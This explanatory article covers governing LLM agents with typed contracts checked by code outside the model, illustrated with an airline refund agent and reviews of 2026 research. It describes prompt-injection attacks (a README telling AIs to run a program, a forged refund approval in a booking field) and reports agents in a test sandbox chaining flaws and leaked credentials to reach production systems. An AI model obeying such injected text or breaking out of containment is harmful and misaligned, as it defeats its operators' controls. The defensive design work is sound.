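# Separating a governing layer from the interaction layer of LLM agents with typed contracts

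## What the pattern is and where it comes from

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions as well as words, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment. The agent can be divided into two parts: the model, which talks with the user and proposes actions, and ordinary code outside it, which holds the passwords and rules and determines which proposals run. Proposals reach that code only through typed contracts, which describe the permitted messages in a form that a program can check. The main ideas behind this division come from computer security in the 1970s and software engineering around 1990.

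An airline might use an LLM agent for customer service. Passengers write to it in ordinary language, and it can look up bookings, change them and pay refunds. The airline wants it to settle routine cases without staff, but never to pay a refund that the fare rules forbid.

### How an agent acts

By itself, a language model only continues the text it is given, called the context. To let it act, developers add descriptions of available functions to the context, and the model can then write a structured request, called a tool call, for a program to run one of them. A tool call names an operation, such as a refund, and supplies values for its parameters, such as a booking reference and an amount. The program runs the function and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that delegate work to one another, points out that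 the sequence of calls is not fixed in advance. It develops step by step from how the model interprets its context, which includes unvetted documents and tool results.

Suppose a passenger writes that the airline cancelled her flight. The model writes a call to look up the booking, and the program fetches the record. The model then writes a call for a refund, and the program pays it. The payment is a side effect, a change outside the conversation. Until the program acts on the refund call, the model has produced only text. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) uses "execution boundary" for the line between the model's decision and the event in the world, and places enforcement there because enforcement is not possible anywhere else.

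The difficulty starts in the model's context, where the airline's instructions, the passenger's messages, the booking record and the results of earlier calls form one stream of text. Developers label each part by its origin and train models to rank the operator's instructions above the rest, but the model still has to interpret those labels like any other text. A conventional booking program separates instructions from data more firmly, because it stores a passenger's remark as a string of characters and never runs it, whatever it contains. In a language model, a sentence from the remark field can influence the next action in the same way as one from the airline.

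Prompt injection exploits this by putting text where the agent will read it and the model will treat it as an instruction. The attacker may type the text directly into the conversation or, in indirect prompt injection, plant it in a web page, an email or a file for the agent to find later. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant whose user asks it to find a popular Python project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's README file telling any AI to download and run a certain program. The assistant reads the file as part of the task, and the model includes the line in its plan and calls the command-line tool. A passenger could try the same on the airline by writing in a booking's special-requests field that a supervisor has approved a refund of 5,000 euros.

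Cleaning the input and marking its parts more strictly make such attacks less successful but don't end them. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites a success rate of roughly 24% against agents built on GPT-4, and nearly double that for reinforced attacks. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the number is a poor guide to current models. The paper also cites a result that bears more directly on where to put a rule, involving tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. When the restriction was stated only in the prompt, unauthorised calls occurred at rates of 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered the range to between 4% and 37%. The rate was zero when a separate program removed the forbidden tools from the catalogue before the model received it. This result nearly follows from the design, since a model can hardly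 call a tool that the program doesn't offer, but designers of two-layer agents want restrictions that work this way because they don't depend on the model's obedience.

### The two layers and the contract

The interaction layer is the part of the agent where the language model talks with the user, reads material and proposes actions. The governing layer is the code outside the model that holds credentials, rules, state and records, and determines whether a proposed action runs. In the airline agent, the model never has the key to the payment system. It can request a refund, and code in the governing layer, which has the key, either issues the refund or rejects the request.

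A typed contract is a machine-checkable description of what may pass between the layers. It specifies the form of the message, the permitted values, the conditions, the authority behind the request and the results that come back. "Typed" is a term from programming languages, where a value's type (a number, a date, a piece of text) determines what a program may do with it. A contract's schema defines the fields of a message and the type of value each may hold. For a refund, the schema might require a booking reference and an amount in euros, and a separate condition might limit the amount to what the passenger paid. Code can check both without using the model. If the airline used a second language model for the check instead, the planted sentence in the special-requests field might influence that model too.

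The interaction layer and the governing layer have no settled names; "shell" and "substrate" are one pair among several. *Persona-Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) divides a freely editable persona from audited execution. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) separates the model's proposals from execution that the host program authorises. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual survey without experiments, distinguishes a "probabilistic execution plane", where the model runs, from a "deterministic control plane". The word "execution" therefore refers to the governed side in Xi's scheme but to the model's side in that of Lin and colleagues.

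Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, draw nearly the same line as Jin and colleagues, for agents that offer prices, grant refunds and make payments. Their layer checks each proposal against the agent's role, company policy and economic limits, then approves it, revises it, blocks it or passes it to someone else. In their own tests, unsafe executions fell from 88% to 0% and valid successes rose from 12% to 96%. The 88% starting rate suggests that the test scenarios put heavy pressure on the model, so an airline should not expect a gain of that size on ordinary traffic. Shi and colleagues attribute the rise in valid successes to combining the checks with a structured way of recovering from a refusal, and found that neither prompting nor blocking alone accounted for it.

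The word "substrate" also has different meanings. Dehghantanha uses it for the sandboxes, brokers and validators through which tools run, which is close to the governing layer. In *State Twins* (2026), on software for decentralised finance, the substrate is a set of typed functions beneath a thin agent layer, designed to stay the same when the protocols for calling tools change. The model is still free to combine these functions as it likes.

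A related but more speculative proposal, from discussions of artificial general intelligence, uses the language model only as an interface. Beneath it are separate layers for reasoning, memory, values and supervision of the whole system. This separation is meant to let researchers isolate and observe the parts that keep the system's aims in line with human ones. Most of the reasoning would happen below the language model, whereas the airline's governing layer only compares a request with a rule.

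### Older ideas behind it

The clearest ancestor of this division is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program, and concluded that adding protection to a finished system could not stop such a user. The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is in effect a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells.

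Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He used a Honeywell machine of the time to show how restrictive these are. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while most of the operating system ran on a program's behalf, which violated the second requirement. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

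In an LLM agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted program. The model cannot serve as its own monitor because it fails the size requirement, since nobody can exhaustively analyse a network with billions of parameters. Anderson argued that when testers fail to break into a system, its security remains unknown, and the same is true of a model that withstands every injection its testers think of. He expressly left some tasks outside the monitor, including the identification of users. The airline's refund check likewise depends on another part of the system to establish who the passenger is.

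*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. In its first example, an airline reservations clerk may book and cancel for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for his own flights. Under the principle of *least privilege*, every program and user has only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit afterwards. In the airline agent, the function that looks up bookings should therefore not be able to make payments.

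Saltzer and Schroeder also propose complete mediation, which requires an authority check on every access to every object, and fail-safe defaults, which make refusal the normal case and require a reason for permission. They favor refusal by default because people soon notice when a gap in a list of permissions blocks something legitimate, whereas whatever a list of prohibitions mistakenly lets through may stay hidden for years of normal use. They present the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and caution that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms can lead to false confidence in the whole system.

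The pattern also draws on separation of duties, an accounting rule that the person who requests a payment cannot be the one who approves it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) relays an objection to applying the rule to agents unchanged, which is that agents, unlike humans, can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another. If an airline made one model the supervisor of another, their judgments might not be independent, which is a reason to leave approval to code or to a person.

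The word "contract" comes from a different tradition. In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), Meyer compares a call from one piece of software to another with hiring a courier. The client hands over a parcel of no more than five kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it across Paris within four hours. In software, the client must satisfy a *precondition* before the call, and the supplier must satisfy a *postcondition* afterwards. For example, Meyer's routine for adding a node to a tree requires that the new node exist and ensures, among other things, that the number of children rises by one. A failed precondition means the bug is in the caller, while a failed postcondition means it is in the routine.

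Meyer wanted these contracts to reduce checking. He described them as agreements between honest parties and argued against testing the same condition on both sides of a call, because redundant tests add complexity and complexity leads to errors. This argument does not apply to an agent's governing layer, which receives calls from a component that anyone with access to the context may have influenced. The layer has to test every precondition on every call, however carefully the model is prompted to respect them. The pattern does keep the form of Meyer's contracts, an explicit statement of what must hold before and after an action.

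*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) adapts the form to agents that hand tasks to other agents, with safety rules and limits on tokens (the units of text that models process) and cost. Its measurements suggest that simple checks add very little overhead. Adding a contract lengthened a task message from 972 to 1,497 bytes, and checking the deadline and budget took 0.45 microseconds per result, while the model took half a second to five seconds to reply. Checking a condition that requires a new query to the airline's booking database would take longer.

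### What the pattern assumes and what it promises

Anderson assumed a human adversary. A threat model states what may go wrong and who may cause it, and the usual one for agents covers more sources of harm but does not treat the model itself as malicious. Jin and colleagues, for example, treat the model as an unreliable component that may misread a policy, generalise too far from its context, choose an unsafe action or follow an attacker's text. That text can come from a user, a web page, a tool's output, a tool's description or another agent. They assume that the host program and the enforcement code work correctly, and they do not count natural-language instructions as a security boundary. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

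These assumptions affect the *trusted computing base*, all the code that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and system prompt because anyone who tampers with them can undermine the system. A strict version of the two-layer design tries to exclude both from the trusted computing base. For example, the cap on refunds should hold whatever the weights contain if it is enforced entirely in the governing layer.

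The pattern makes sense even if the model is not hostile, but the model's behaviour can come close to an attacker's. *Subjects, Not Authors* recounts an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, in a test environment without direct internet access, used a permitted store of software packages to send messages to one another. They then combined previously unknown flaws in that store and in Hugging Face's systems with publicly exposed credentials, and reached Hugging Face's production systems. The paper offers the case as evidence that rules in prompts do not hold. However, the barrier was already outside the model, and the agents found faults in it. The case therefore seems better evidence that a governing layer that can contain mistakes may still be too weak for a capable model that searches for a way around it.

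The pattern is meant to limit the actions an agent can take. If the contract caps a refund at the fare and the passenger paid 240 euros, no wording in a message or booking record should produce a refund of 5,000 euros, provided that every refund goes through the check and the code behind the check is correct. Jin and colleagues do not claim that their system has a formal proof of safety, protects against a compromised host machine, or ensures that an outside service will behave properly after receiving an authorised request.

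The pattern also doesn't ensure that the model's text is true or its choices are wise. The airline agent can wrongly tell a passenger that her ticket is non-refundable, and she may give up a claim worth 240 euros without the agent making any tool call for the governing layer to examine. The airline could reduce this risk by having code insert the fare conditions from the booking record into the reply, but the model would still write the rest of the reply.

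## How the agent is divided into two layers

### What goes on each side

A component belongs in the governing layer if neither a prompt injection nor a careless prompt edit should be able to change it. A component can stay in the interaction layer if the agent needs it to be flexible and the governing layer can stop its mistakes before they cause side effects.

In the airline agent, conversation belongs in the interaction layer because it takes a language model to understand and answer a passenger's complaint. Tone belongs there too, since the airline's staff will want to adjust it often and a brusque reply doesn't move any money. The case for putting planning there is less obvious because a plan leads to actions. But the model needs the freedom to decide, for example, to look up the booking, read the fare conditions and then request a refund, because passengers combine requests in ways that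 no programmer can list in advance. If the plan is bad, the governing layer can still refuse any step that has a side effect.

The credentials have to be in the governing layer, because a planted instruction could lead the model to print a payment key that is in its context. The refund rules need the same protection. So does session state, the record of what has happened so far, such as whether the passenger has logged in and whether the airline has already paid her. A model answers such questions from its context, where a passenger can write that the first payment never arrived, but nothing she writes there changes the database entry for the payment. Execution, meaning the code that calls the bank, also belongs in the governing layer, with the credentials it uses. Audit records belong there too, because code can write an entry at the moment of payment, whereas a model's account of its own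 actions is only generated text.

Long-term memory falls on both sides. Code stores and selects the notes from earlier sessions, but the model reads them like any other text. Lin and colleagues treat such overlaps as normal, with every layer spanning both the probabilistic and deterministic planes to some degree.

Agentao, open-source software by Jin and colleagues, is an example of this division. It runs an agent inside another application, called the host. It gives each tool call from the model a stable identifier, decodes the arguments and finds the tool named in the call. A decision function then takes the tool, the arguments, the current state and the policy, and returns one of three results: allow, deny, or ask the host for confirmation. If the call is denied, the model receives the denial as a message and can propose something else.

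Agentao first applies fixed safety checks, then a read-only restriction if the user has set one, then the denials for the current run, then the host's rules, and finally the presets of the chosen mode. Because the denials for the run come before the host's rules, a broad permission cannot cancel a restriction that someone set for a single task. The "plan" mode separates planning from execution by letting the model inspect and plan but denying it file and memory writes.

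The last step of the procedure is weaker, because Agentao allows a valid call if no rule matches it and the tool itself does not require confirmation. This reverses the fail-safe default of Saltzer and Schroeder. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative because it refuses malformed calls, unknown tools and unclear authority. But an airline that used Agentao would have to remember to write a rule for its refund tool or mark the tool as requiring confirmation.

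The contract is between Agentao and the host. It exposes the active permissions and a stream of events, and requires every executed call to produce three events in order: the decision, the start, and the completion or failure. An auditor who found a payment with a start event but no earlier decision would know that something had bypassed the check.

### The argument for separating the persona

Agentao checks what the model proposes, whatever instructions the model has received. Xi examines what happens when people keep changing those instructions. He uses the term "persona" for the instructions, the agent's tone and the way it presents itself. Companies edit the persona weekly or even daily to improve the agent, and the people who edit it are usually not the people who certify the agent's actions. But auditors want every action that changes something to pass a gate and leave a record that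 later edits cannot affect.

Xi's Persona-Execution Separation aims to allow persona edits without approval or re-checking of the execution side, make every state-changing action traceable, and keep persona edits from disturbing that traceability. He argues that these goals conflict when everything sits in one trust domain, where the same access rules and audit policy apply throughout. Strict rules require new approval for each change of tone, while loose rules make the audit trail unreliable.

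The conflict comes from a feature of language models that Xi calls representational indistinguishability. Suppose the airline's marketing department adds a line to the prompt asking the agent to do everything it can to make passengers happy. This might be a change of tone or of refund policy, and it is unclear from the text which is meant. Both kinds of edit change the same natural-language context, so there is no reliable signal for distinguishing them.

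Xi derives from this premise three things that any working solution must contain. The first is typed change objects, which record at the time of an edit whether it concerns the persona or the execution. The second is an enforcement point outside the model's context, because an injected instruction can override a gate inside that context. The third is a stable audit anchor, an identity in the records that stays the same when the persona changes, so that refunds from March and June can still be traced to the same agent. Xi argues that anyone who builds all three inside a single domain has rebuilt his design with its parts more tightly coupled.

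He calls his argument constructive, meaning that the design is the least demanding one he found, though others are conceivable, and that it carries no formal guarantee. He rejects the claim that a single domain is impossible, since ordinary access-control systems already apply different rules to different types of object within one domain.

The premise is true of text that the model reads, but an agent also includes code. If the cap on refunds is in code, nobody will mistake an edit to it for a change of tone. The argument therefore seems most convincing as a reason to move execution rules out of the prompt. After that, most changes can be classified by whether they edit a prompt file or a program.

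Labeling an edit helps only if the part of the system that executes actions never reads persona text. Otherwise, marketing could file the line about happy passengers under "persona" in good faith, and a model that reads it before choosing an action might still propose more refunds. Xi's design meets this condition, but it is not one of his three elements.

The claim about cost is the weakest part of the argument. Xi did not build a single-domain system with the three elements and compare costs. He also treats any such system as a reconstruction of his own design, so it is hard to see what result would count against the claim.

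### How Persona-Execution Separation works

Xi developed the design in a pilot platform for financial firms, which he refers to by the pseudonym FIA Workbench. Its agents, presented as digital employees, prepare regulatory filings, research and memos for investment committees. Each agent has a conversational side, where staff talk to it and edit it, and an execution side, where it carries out standard operating procedures. A procedure is a versioned sequence of steps, such as retrieving documents and then generating a memo. Code controls when the agent moves from one step to the next.

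The full persona exists only on the conversational side. The execution side has forms, an engine and a ledger, but no personality. The developers considered giving it a read-only copy of the persona so that its forms would sound consistent, but rejected the idea because the two copies would have to be kept in sync. They had already seen two digital employees' copies of the same procedure diverge.

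The conversational side therefore holds a list of identifiers for the procedures it may start, while the procedures themselves, with their logic and version history, stay on the execution side. To start one, the agent submits a work order, which code checks against a schema as it crosses the boundary. The developers also rejected free-form messages between the two sides, because only a fixed format keeps the exchanges auditable, and they refused to give the model access to the execution side's full interface.

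Only the surface of the persona can be edited freely. The core identity beneath it consists of the employee's name, roster entry, role limits and permitted procedures. Changes to the core need approval, and audit records attach to it. In the airline's case, marketing could freely rewrite every sentence the agent uses to introduce itself, but would need approval to add "issue vouchers" to its list of procedures.

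Apart from work orders, the basic design lets only status summaries and links pass between the two sides, and code blocks everything else by default. Status summaries return to the conversation and show the user which step a job has reached and who is responsible for it. Links carry the conversation's identifier, so a user who opens the ledger can return to the same chat. Data such as client records and figures stays on the execution side. For example, the agent would tell an airline passenger that her refund is awaiting approval, but the model would never receive her card details.

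In practice, the developers had to loosen the rule on data because document retrieval returned whole passages instead of summaries. They made retrieval an official exception and ran the passages through software that masks sensitive content. The protection therefore depends on how accurately someone has marked which fields may leave, and on how well the masking works.

Material can also move from an individual's workspace into the organisation's. This requires a separate kind of work order, which the system can create only in a state that awaits approval. This rule implemented a compliance requirement. Xi traces the pattern to five decisions the team made between 19 July and 17 August 2026, each for its own immediate reason. Four of them have a written record of the rejected alternatives.

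The design creates ongoing work for operators, who must understand two sets of rules and keep one identity consistent across them. Xi recommends it only where several people share an agent, someone must audit its actions, and the persona will change often. Elsewhere, he considers a single domain defensible and easier to run.

### What Xi's tests found

Xi tested his own pilot system in an environment that its development team ran, without ordinary users. He first checked whether any persona edit forced the execution side to repeat an approval or compliance review, or invalidated a record. He made five edits of increasing severity, from a small tone change to an instruction to skip approvals and rewrite the audit log, and tested them all on each of five models. None had any of these effects. Xi does not present this as a discovery, because persona edits never reach the execution side and any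 other result would have meant a software fault.

In a second test, which could fail more easily, Xi ran the same investment memo before and after a persona edit and compared the records. The steps, tools, fixed parameters and approvals matched, and no trace of the persona appeared in the fields he checked. The free text that the model wrote as arguments differed, but it differed just as much between two runs with no edit. Four of the five models passed. The fifth, qwen3.8-max, repeated its searches until it hit the limit on rounds in all four attempts without technical errors, and Xi could not establish why.

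Xi also inspected the code before and after the redesign. Two of the checks pass only on a lenient reading. The persona can still be edited in more than one place, contrary to the plan, but he counts the check as passed because none of those places feeds the execution side. Retrieval still returns document text, but he counts that check as passed because masking now covers the text.

The most informative result comes from a version of the platform dated 14 August, before the separation. Xi expected to use it as a contrast, but persona edits did not affect the governed procedures there either. The order of tools and the fixed fields were identical in all five trials because the code for those procedures never read the persona. When he connected that code to the persona, execution changed in both trials on each of two models. He describes the older version as decoupled "by omission, not by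 construction", meaning that a programmer could have undone the protection without breaking any rule.

This finding supports written boundaries but weakens the case for the larger design. The older version shows that the persona does not affect execution as long as the execution code does not read it, with or without two trust domains. Even after Xi connected the persona to execution, it changed only the wording of the output, because the procedure fixed the tool sequence and approvals in code.

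Xi then repeated the experiment in a small coding agent he built for the purpose, running five rounds on each of five models from four providers. The persona was a programming style, and the procedure was to generate code, check its syntax and report. When he changed the style, the generated code followed the new style, but the steps stayed the same in all 25 rounds. When he rewrote the procedure to skip a step, the steps changed in all 25, as they did when he inserted the persona's instructions into the procedure's definition. Xi concedes that the code already guarantees the first result. The last result shows the effect of a wrong connection, which is worse here than in the financial pilot because the persona could rewrite the steps themselves.

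The checks at the boundary took little time. In the coding agent, they added about 0.2 milliseconds per round. In the pilot, which scans real content and writes audit records to a database, they took 69.4 milliseconds of a 62.9-second job (0.110%) and 41.0 milliseconds of a 52.1-second job (0.079%). These percentages are low partly because the models are slow. They leave out time spent waiting for approval, which was about one second per round in the test and would be far longer if a busy employee had to read each request.

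The pilot requests approval only when it authorises a task. It does not check the tool calls inside a procedure against the approval rules, although the platform still scans content and records what happens. This makes long jobs practical, but whoever approves a task has not seen the arguments that the model will write at later steps.

By design, the persona still influences what the conversational side requests. Xi fixed the inputs, so none of the tests measured whether a different persona would start different jobs. An airline agent whose persona became more generous might submit twice as many refund requests, each within the rules. Xi also lists the possibility that an attacker persuades the agent to submit a permitted work order, which checks on the order's form would not catch. His own limited attack test found a fault on the governing side that could allow two simultaneous submissions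 of the same approval to both succeed. He fixed it, but in a payment system such a fault might release the same refund twice.

Xi leaves one problem with the audit records open. On 10 September, a provider retired one of the models he had used and began routing its name to a successor, with no sign to the caller. A record that contains only the model's name therefore doesn't establish which model produced an action. He suggests recording the identifier of the model that actually answered, along with the version of the persona.

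### Other places to draw the line

Xi and Jin and colleagues both use the governing layer to check whether an action may run. In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain (2026) uses it to check whether the reasons for an action have been established. He focuses on decisions where feedback comes late and mistakes have serious consequences, and he worries that assistants agree too readily with the people they advise.

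In Jain's example, a physics teacher wants to move a student on to harder material because the student scores 85% on routine drills. The decision depends on the premise that drill scores show real understanding, but the student turns out to be unable to explain the idea or use it in a new setting. Jain would store that premise as an object with a status of draft, contested, committed or rejected. The language model may propose a change of status, but code outside it checks whether the change is legal and whether the evidence meets the teacher's standard. The system blocks the decision until every premise it depends on is committed. The teacher can override the block, in which case the system logs the risk.

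Premises also have types, and the type determines the remedy. A dispute about a goal leads to revising the goals, a failed prediction leads to an investigation, and a poor standard of evidence, as in the example, leads to negotiating the standard. Jain keeps all this outside the model because a model can produce a persuasive justification on demand, which is not a record that anyone can audit or correct.

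The gate can check only premises that are in the record. If the model never registers the assumption about drill scores, or fails to link it to the decision, the code finds nothing uncommitted and lets the decision through. A refund check is less prone to this failure because the amount is a required field and its absence is obvious. Jain predicts that teams using such a system would reach equally good decisions sooner and accept fewer bad recommendations, but he reports no experiment.

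Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, use the word "substrate" in yet another sense. They ask what must stay the same for an agent to remain the same agent when its owner replaces the model, the surrounding software or the server. Their persistent substrate consists of the agent's identity, its memory, and its "body", which includes code, prompts, tools and policies. The model belongs to a separate "execution substrate" that the owner can replace.

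Their design therefore divides the agent differently from the others. It keeps prompts and policies together in the body, whereas Xi tries to keep the persona separate from execution. All the designs store unfinished work outside the model. If the airline replaces its model while a refund is in progress, the new model can continue the task from the record instead of reconstructing it from an old conversation.

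When the agent moves between servers, two copies with the same name and the same instruction to pay may exist for a time, a problem the refund cap does not solve. Zhao and Zhao handle this with an authority number that rises at each move. The old copy stops taking work before the transfer, and the parts of the system that enforce the number reject requests carrying an earlier one. Before an outside action, the software also records the planned action with a key that lets a cooperating service recognise a repeated request. If the service can neither recognise repeats nor confirm what happened, the software stops rather than risk a second payment.

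In supervised trials, Zhao and Zhao moved an agent from one runtime to another and back five times. All five round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move. In a planned interruption, the system rejected a late reply from the earlier attempt and recorded the task as completed once. Zhao and Zhao do not claim that the agent behaves the same way with a different model. The authority number also does not stop a malicious copy that has its own working credentials, because outside services do not check the number. To stop such a copy, those services would have to revoke its credentials or enforce the number themselves.

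### The case for rules inside the model

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, argue against relying mainly on external governance. They draw on organisational research finding that employees follow rules more reliably when they understand and accept them than when they only fear being caught. They argue that an external filter covers only the cases its designer foresaw, while a model that reasons about a rule's purpose can apply it to new cases. For example, an airline's code can compare a refund with a fare, but it cannot determine whether a passenger's account of a family emergency fits the purpose of a hardship policy.

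In their system, a program collects the rules that apply to the current task and puts them in the prompt. The rules have four levels: all agents, one workflow, one agent, or a temporary situation such as a supply disruption. If two rules conflict, the more general one takes precedence. Before each important action, the model must name the action, review the rules, reason about whether they permit it, and then proceed, correct itself or refer the matter to a person. Each rule includes its reason, which Bandara and colleagues expect to improve compliance. The proposal keeps part of the two-layer design by storing the rules and the log of the model's reasoning outside the model, but the model still decides whether the rules permit an action.

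Tests of the system used software that manages supplies for supermarkets and covered four scenarios, with ten differently worded runs of each. The model's decision was correct in 38 of the 40 runs. All 19 of its referrals to a person were justified, and the reasoning added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. One of the two errors involved a purchase order for $45,000, when the rules required human approval for anything above $10,000. The model's input included the right rules and its reasoning identified the conflict, but it still reached the wrong conclusion.

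An error rate of one in ten on large orders would be hard to accept, and a single comparison in code would have caught the error, provided the code received the correct amount. Most of the rules in the test could be checked in the same way, because they concern an amount, a list of approved suppliers, or permission to read but not write. The rule to contact only suppliers on the approved list exactly covers the scenario in which a manipulated request named an unapproved supplier, although Bandara and colleagues present that scenario as evidence that the model can generalise beyond the stated rules. The test therefore gives little evidence of the kind of generalisation that would justify leaving the decision to the model.

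They also conclude that reasoning inside the model produces more consistent compliance than external enforcement, but their results include no system with external enforcement. They acknowledge that their comparison with employees is limited, because a model reads the rules afresh each time instead of absorbing them over years, and crafted text can get it to ignore them. For applications that need certainty, they recommend adding a deterministic layer as a second safeguard.

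De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), two researchers at the bank Santander, directly compared written policy with external checks in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, artificial banking cases, each with a risk score, a file-completeness score, an amount and up to five regulatory warnings. The model had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case. In one arm, it received the policy as text and applied it alone. In the other, code decided some cases outright, for example by deferring any file less than 15% complete or declining a case with a sanctions warning and a risk score above 0.9. The system in that arm also generated three candidate decisions before the model scored them, rejected explanations that were too short or repetitive, and hid the random seed until scoring ended.

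With ordinary files, 300 in each arm, accuracy rose from 42% to 91%. The researchers were more interested in empty deferrals, where the model postpones a case by remarking on its complexity and gives the human reviewer nothing to work with. These fell from 27% of deferrals to 7%. Decisions still often depended on how the case was presented. When the researchers reordered the fields and softened the language about risk, the decision changed in 33% of cases with the written policy and 26% with the external checks. This is a problem for any proposal that relies on the model to interpret a rule.

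The figures for deferrals are weaker evidence than they seem. Deferrals written by code received full marks automatically, because their templates name the threshold and the missing information. About 41% of the deferrals that the model still wrote in the second arm were empty, so the checks did not improve its explanations. The model deferred so few ordinary cases under the written policy that the difference between 27% and 7% is not statistically significant (p = 0.162). The difference was significant only when the researchers removed information from the files (p = 0.004).

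The rise in accuracy should also be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers set the correct answers by rules that use the same risk scores, warnings and completeness levels as the checks, which favours the checks. Code decided only 32.7% of the cases, so those cases could account for at most 32.7 of the 48.7 percentage points gained, even if the model had got all of them wrong before. At least 16 points must have come from cases that the model still decided, perhaps because it now chose among three candidates. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González did not report accuracy when they switched off the parts of their system one at a time, so their results cannot show what caused this part of the gain.

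They put most weight on the results for incomplete files, where accuracy with the external checks fell to 39% but only 9% of deferrals were empty. They conclude that good governance and good decisions should be measured separately. The distinction is sensible, but their scoring exaggerates it because they set the correct answers before removing information from the files. A deferral for lack of documents could therefore count as an error even when it was the right response to the incomplete file.

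The experiment does not directly refute Bandara and colleagues, because it used a different model and task and left out their step-by-step reasoning. It supports the two-layer design only for rules that code can apply to definite fields. On an ordinary day, two thirds of the bank's cases still went to the model, and the airline would similarly send it the case of a passenger who pleads hardship. The model can read her letter and recommend a refund, but the cap on the amount should not depend on how the model interprets the letter.

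## What a contract for one action contains and how it is checked

The refund cap is one line in a longer contract, which also separates what the model writes from what the governing layer looks up itself.

### A contract for a refund

A contract for the airline's refund tool could look like this:

```
action: issue_refund

fields the model writes
  booking_ref    text, exactly six letters or digits
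  amount_cents   whole number, at least 1
  reason         one of: passenger_cancelled, airline_cancelled,
                 schedule_change

fields the governing layer fills in
  passenger_id   from the login session
  booking        from the airline's records: owner, status, fare type,
                 flight status, amount paid, amount already refunded
  confirmation   from the passenger's click on a button showing the amount

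conditions before the payment
  value          amount_cents <= amount paid - amount already refunded
  precondition   the booking is cancelled, and either the fare is
                 refundable or the airline cancelled the flight
  authority      passenger_id is the owner of the booking
  budget         one payment per confirmation, and at most $20,000
                 in refunds by the agent per day

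conditions after the payment
  the bank's receipt shows the same amount and payment key
  the amount already refunded has risen by amount_cents

result
  paid(receipt) | refused(code, may_retry) | unresolved(payment_key)
```

The contract covers only one call, so separate rules must specify which calls have to come before the refund. The contract also contains only the conditions that someone at the airline thought to write down.

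### The path of one request

Suppose a passenger has cancelled a refundable booking that cost $320, and the model requests a refund of 32,000 cents. The governing layer runs its checks in the order below, and this request passes all of them. For each check, the table gives a failing case and the answer the model receives.

| Check | A case that fails | Answer to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | The call breaks off before its closing bracket | Unreadable call; may retry |
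| Schema | The amount is "320 dollars" | Amount must be a whole number of cents; may retry |
| Value | The amount is 320,000 cents, or $3,200 | At most 32,000 cents refundable; may retry |
| Precondition | The booking is still active | Booking not cancelled; may retry after cancellation |
| Authority | The booking belongs to another customer | Booking not found; do not retry |
| Budget | The agent has already refunded $19,900 today | Daily limit reached; pass to staff |
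| Postcondition | The bank's receipt shows $32 | Unresolved; staff will investigate |

Parsing finds the tool call in the model's output and separates the tool's name from its arguments. If the model only writes "I have refunded your ticket", there is no call and no refund is made. The schema check then compares each argument with its declared type and refuses the call if one doesn't match. A more lenient program might convert "320 dollars" into a number, but it would also have to guess whether "3.200" means three dollars and twenty cents or, as many Europeans would write it, three thousand two hundred dollars. Refusing is safer, and the model can use the error message to correct the call. Dehghantanha counts the schema validators as part of the trusted computing base because a bug in them would let bad calls through.

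The value check rejects $3,200 whether the model added a zero by mistake or followed a planted instruction. It can't catch a wrong amount that is well-formed and below the cap. For example, if the model writes 320 to mean dollars, forgetting that the unit is cents, the program reads $3.20 and the check passes. The passenger may still notice the error, because the governing layer shows her the exact amount and waits for her click before it pays.

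The authority check compares the owner of the booking with the passenger who logged in. Its refusal message is deliberately vague, so that nobody can use the refund tool to find out which booking references exist. The value check could also leak information. If a passenger requested a $3,200 refund on a stranger's booking and the refusal stated the maximum refund, she would learn what the stranger had paid. The program should confirm ownership before it sends any refusal that includes details from the booking record.

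After the click, the program records that it is about to pay, calls the bank with its own credentials, and records the reply. A failed postcondition needs different handling from the earlier failures because money may already have moved. In Meyer's terms, the fault is now in the routine rather than the caller, so asking the model to correct its request would be pointless.

The model receives a typed result that shows whether a retry makes sense. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* proposes error messages with a category, a severity, a retry flag and any partial output. The flag would permit a retry after a broken connection, for example, but not after a policy violation. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested such messages on 100 tasks under attack. Agents completed 37 tasks safely with structured refusals, compared with 9 without them. They completed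 55 when they also used the stated reason to replan. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that blocking alone does not produce successful work. But a detailed refusal also helps an attacker who is probing the rules, so the airline has reason to explain a wrong amount fully but reveal very little about a wrong customer.

### Closed sets of values

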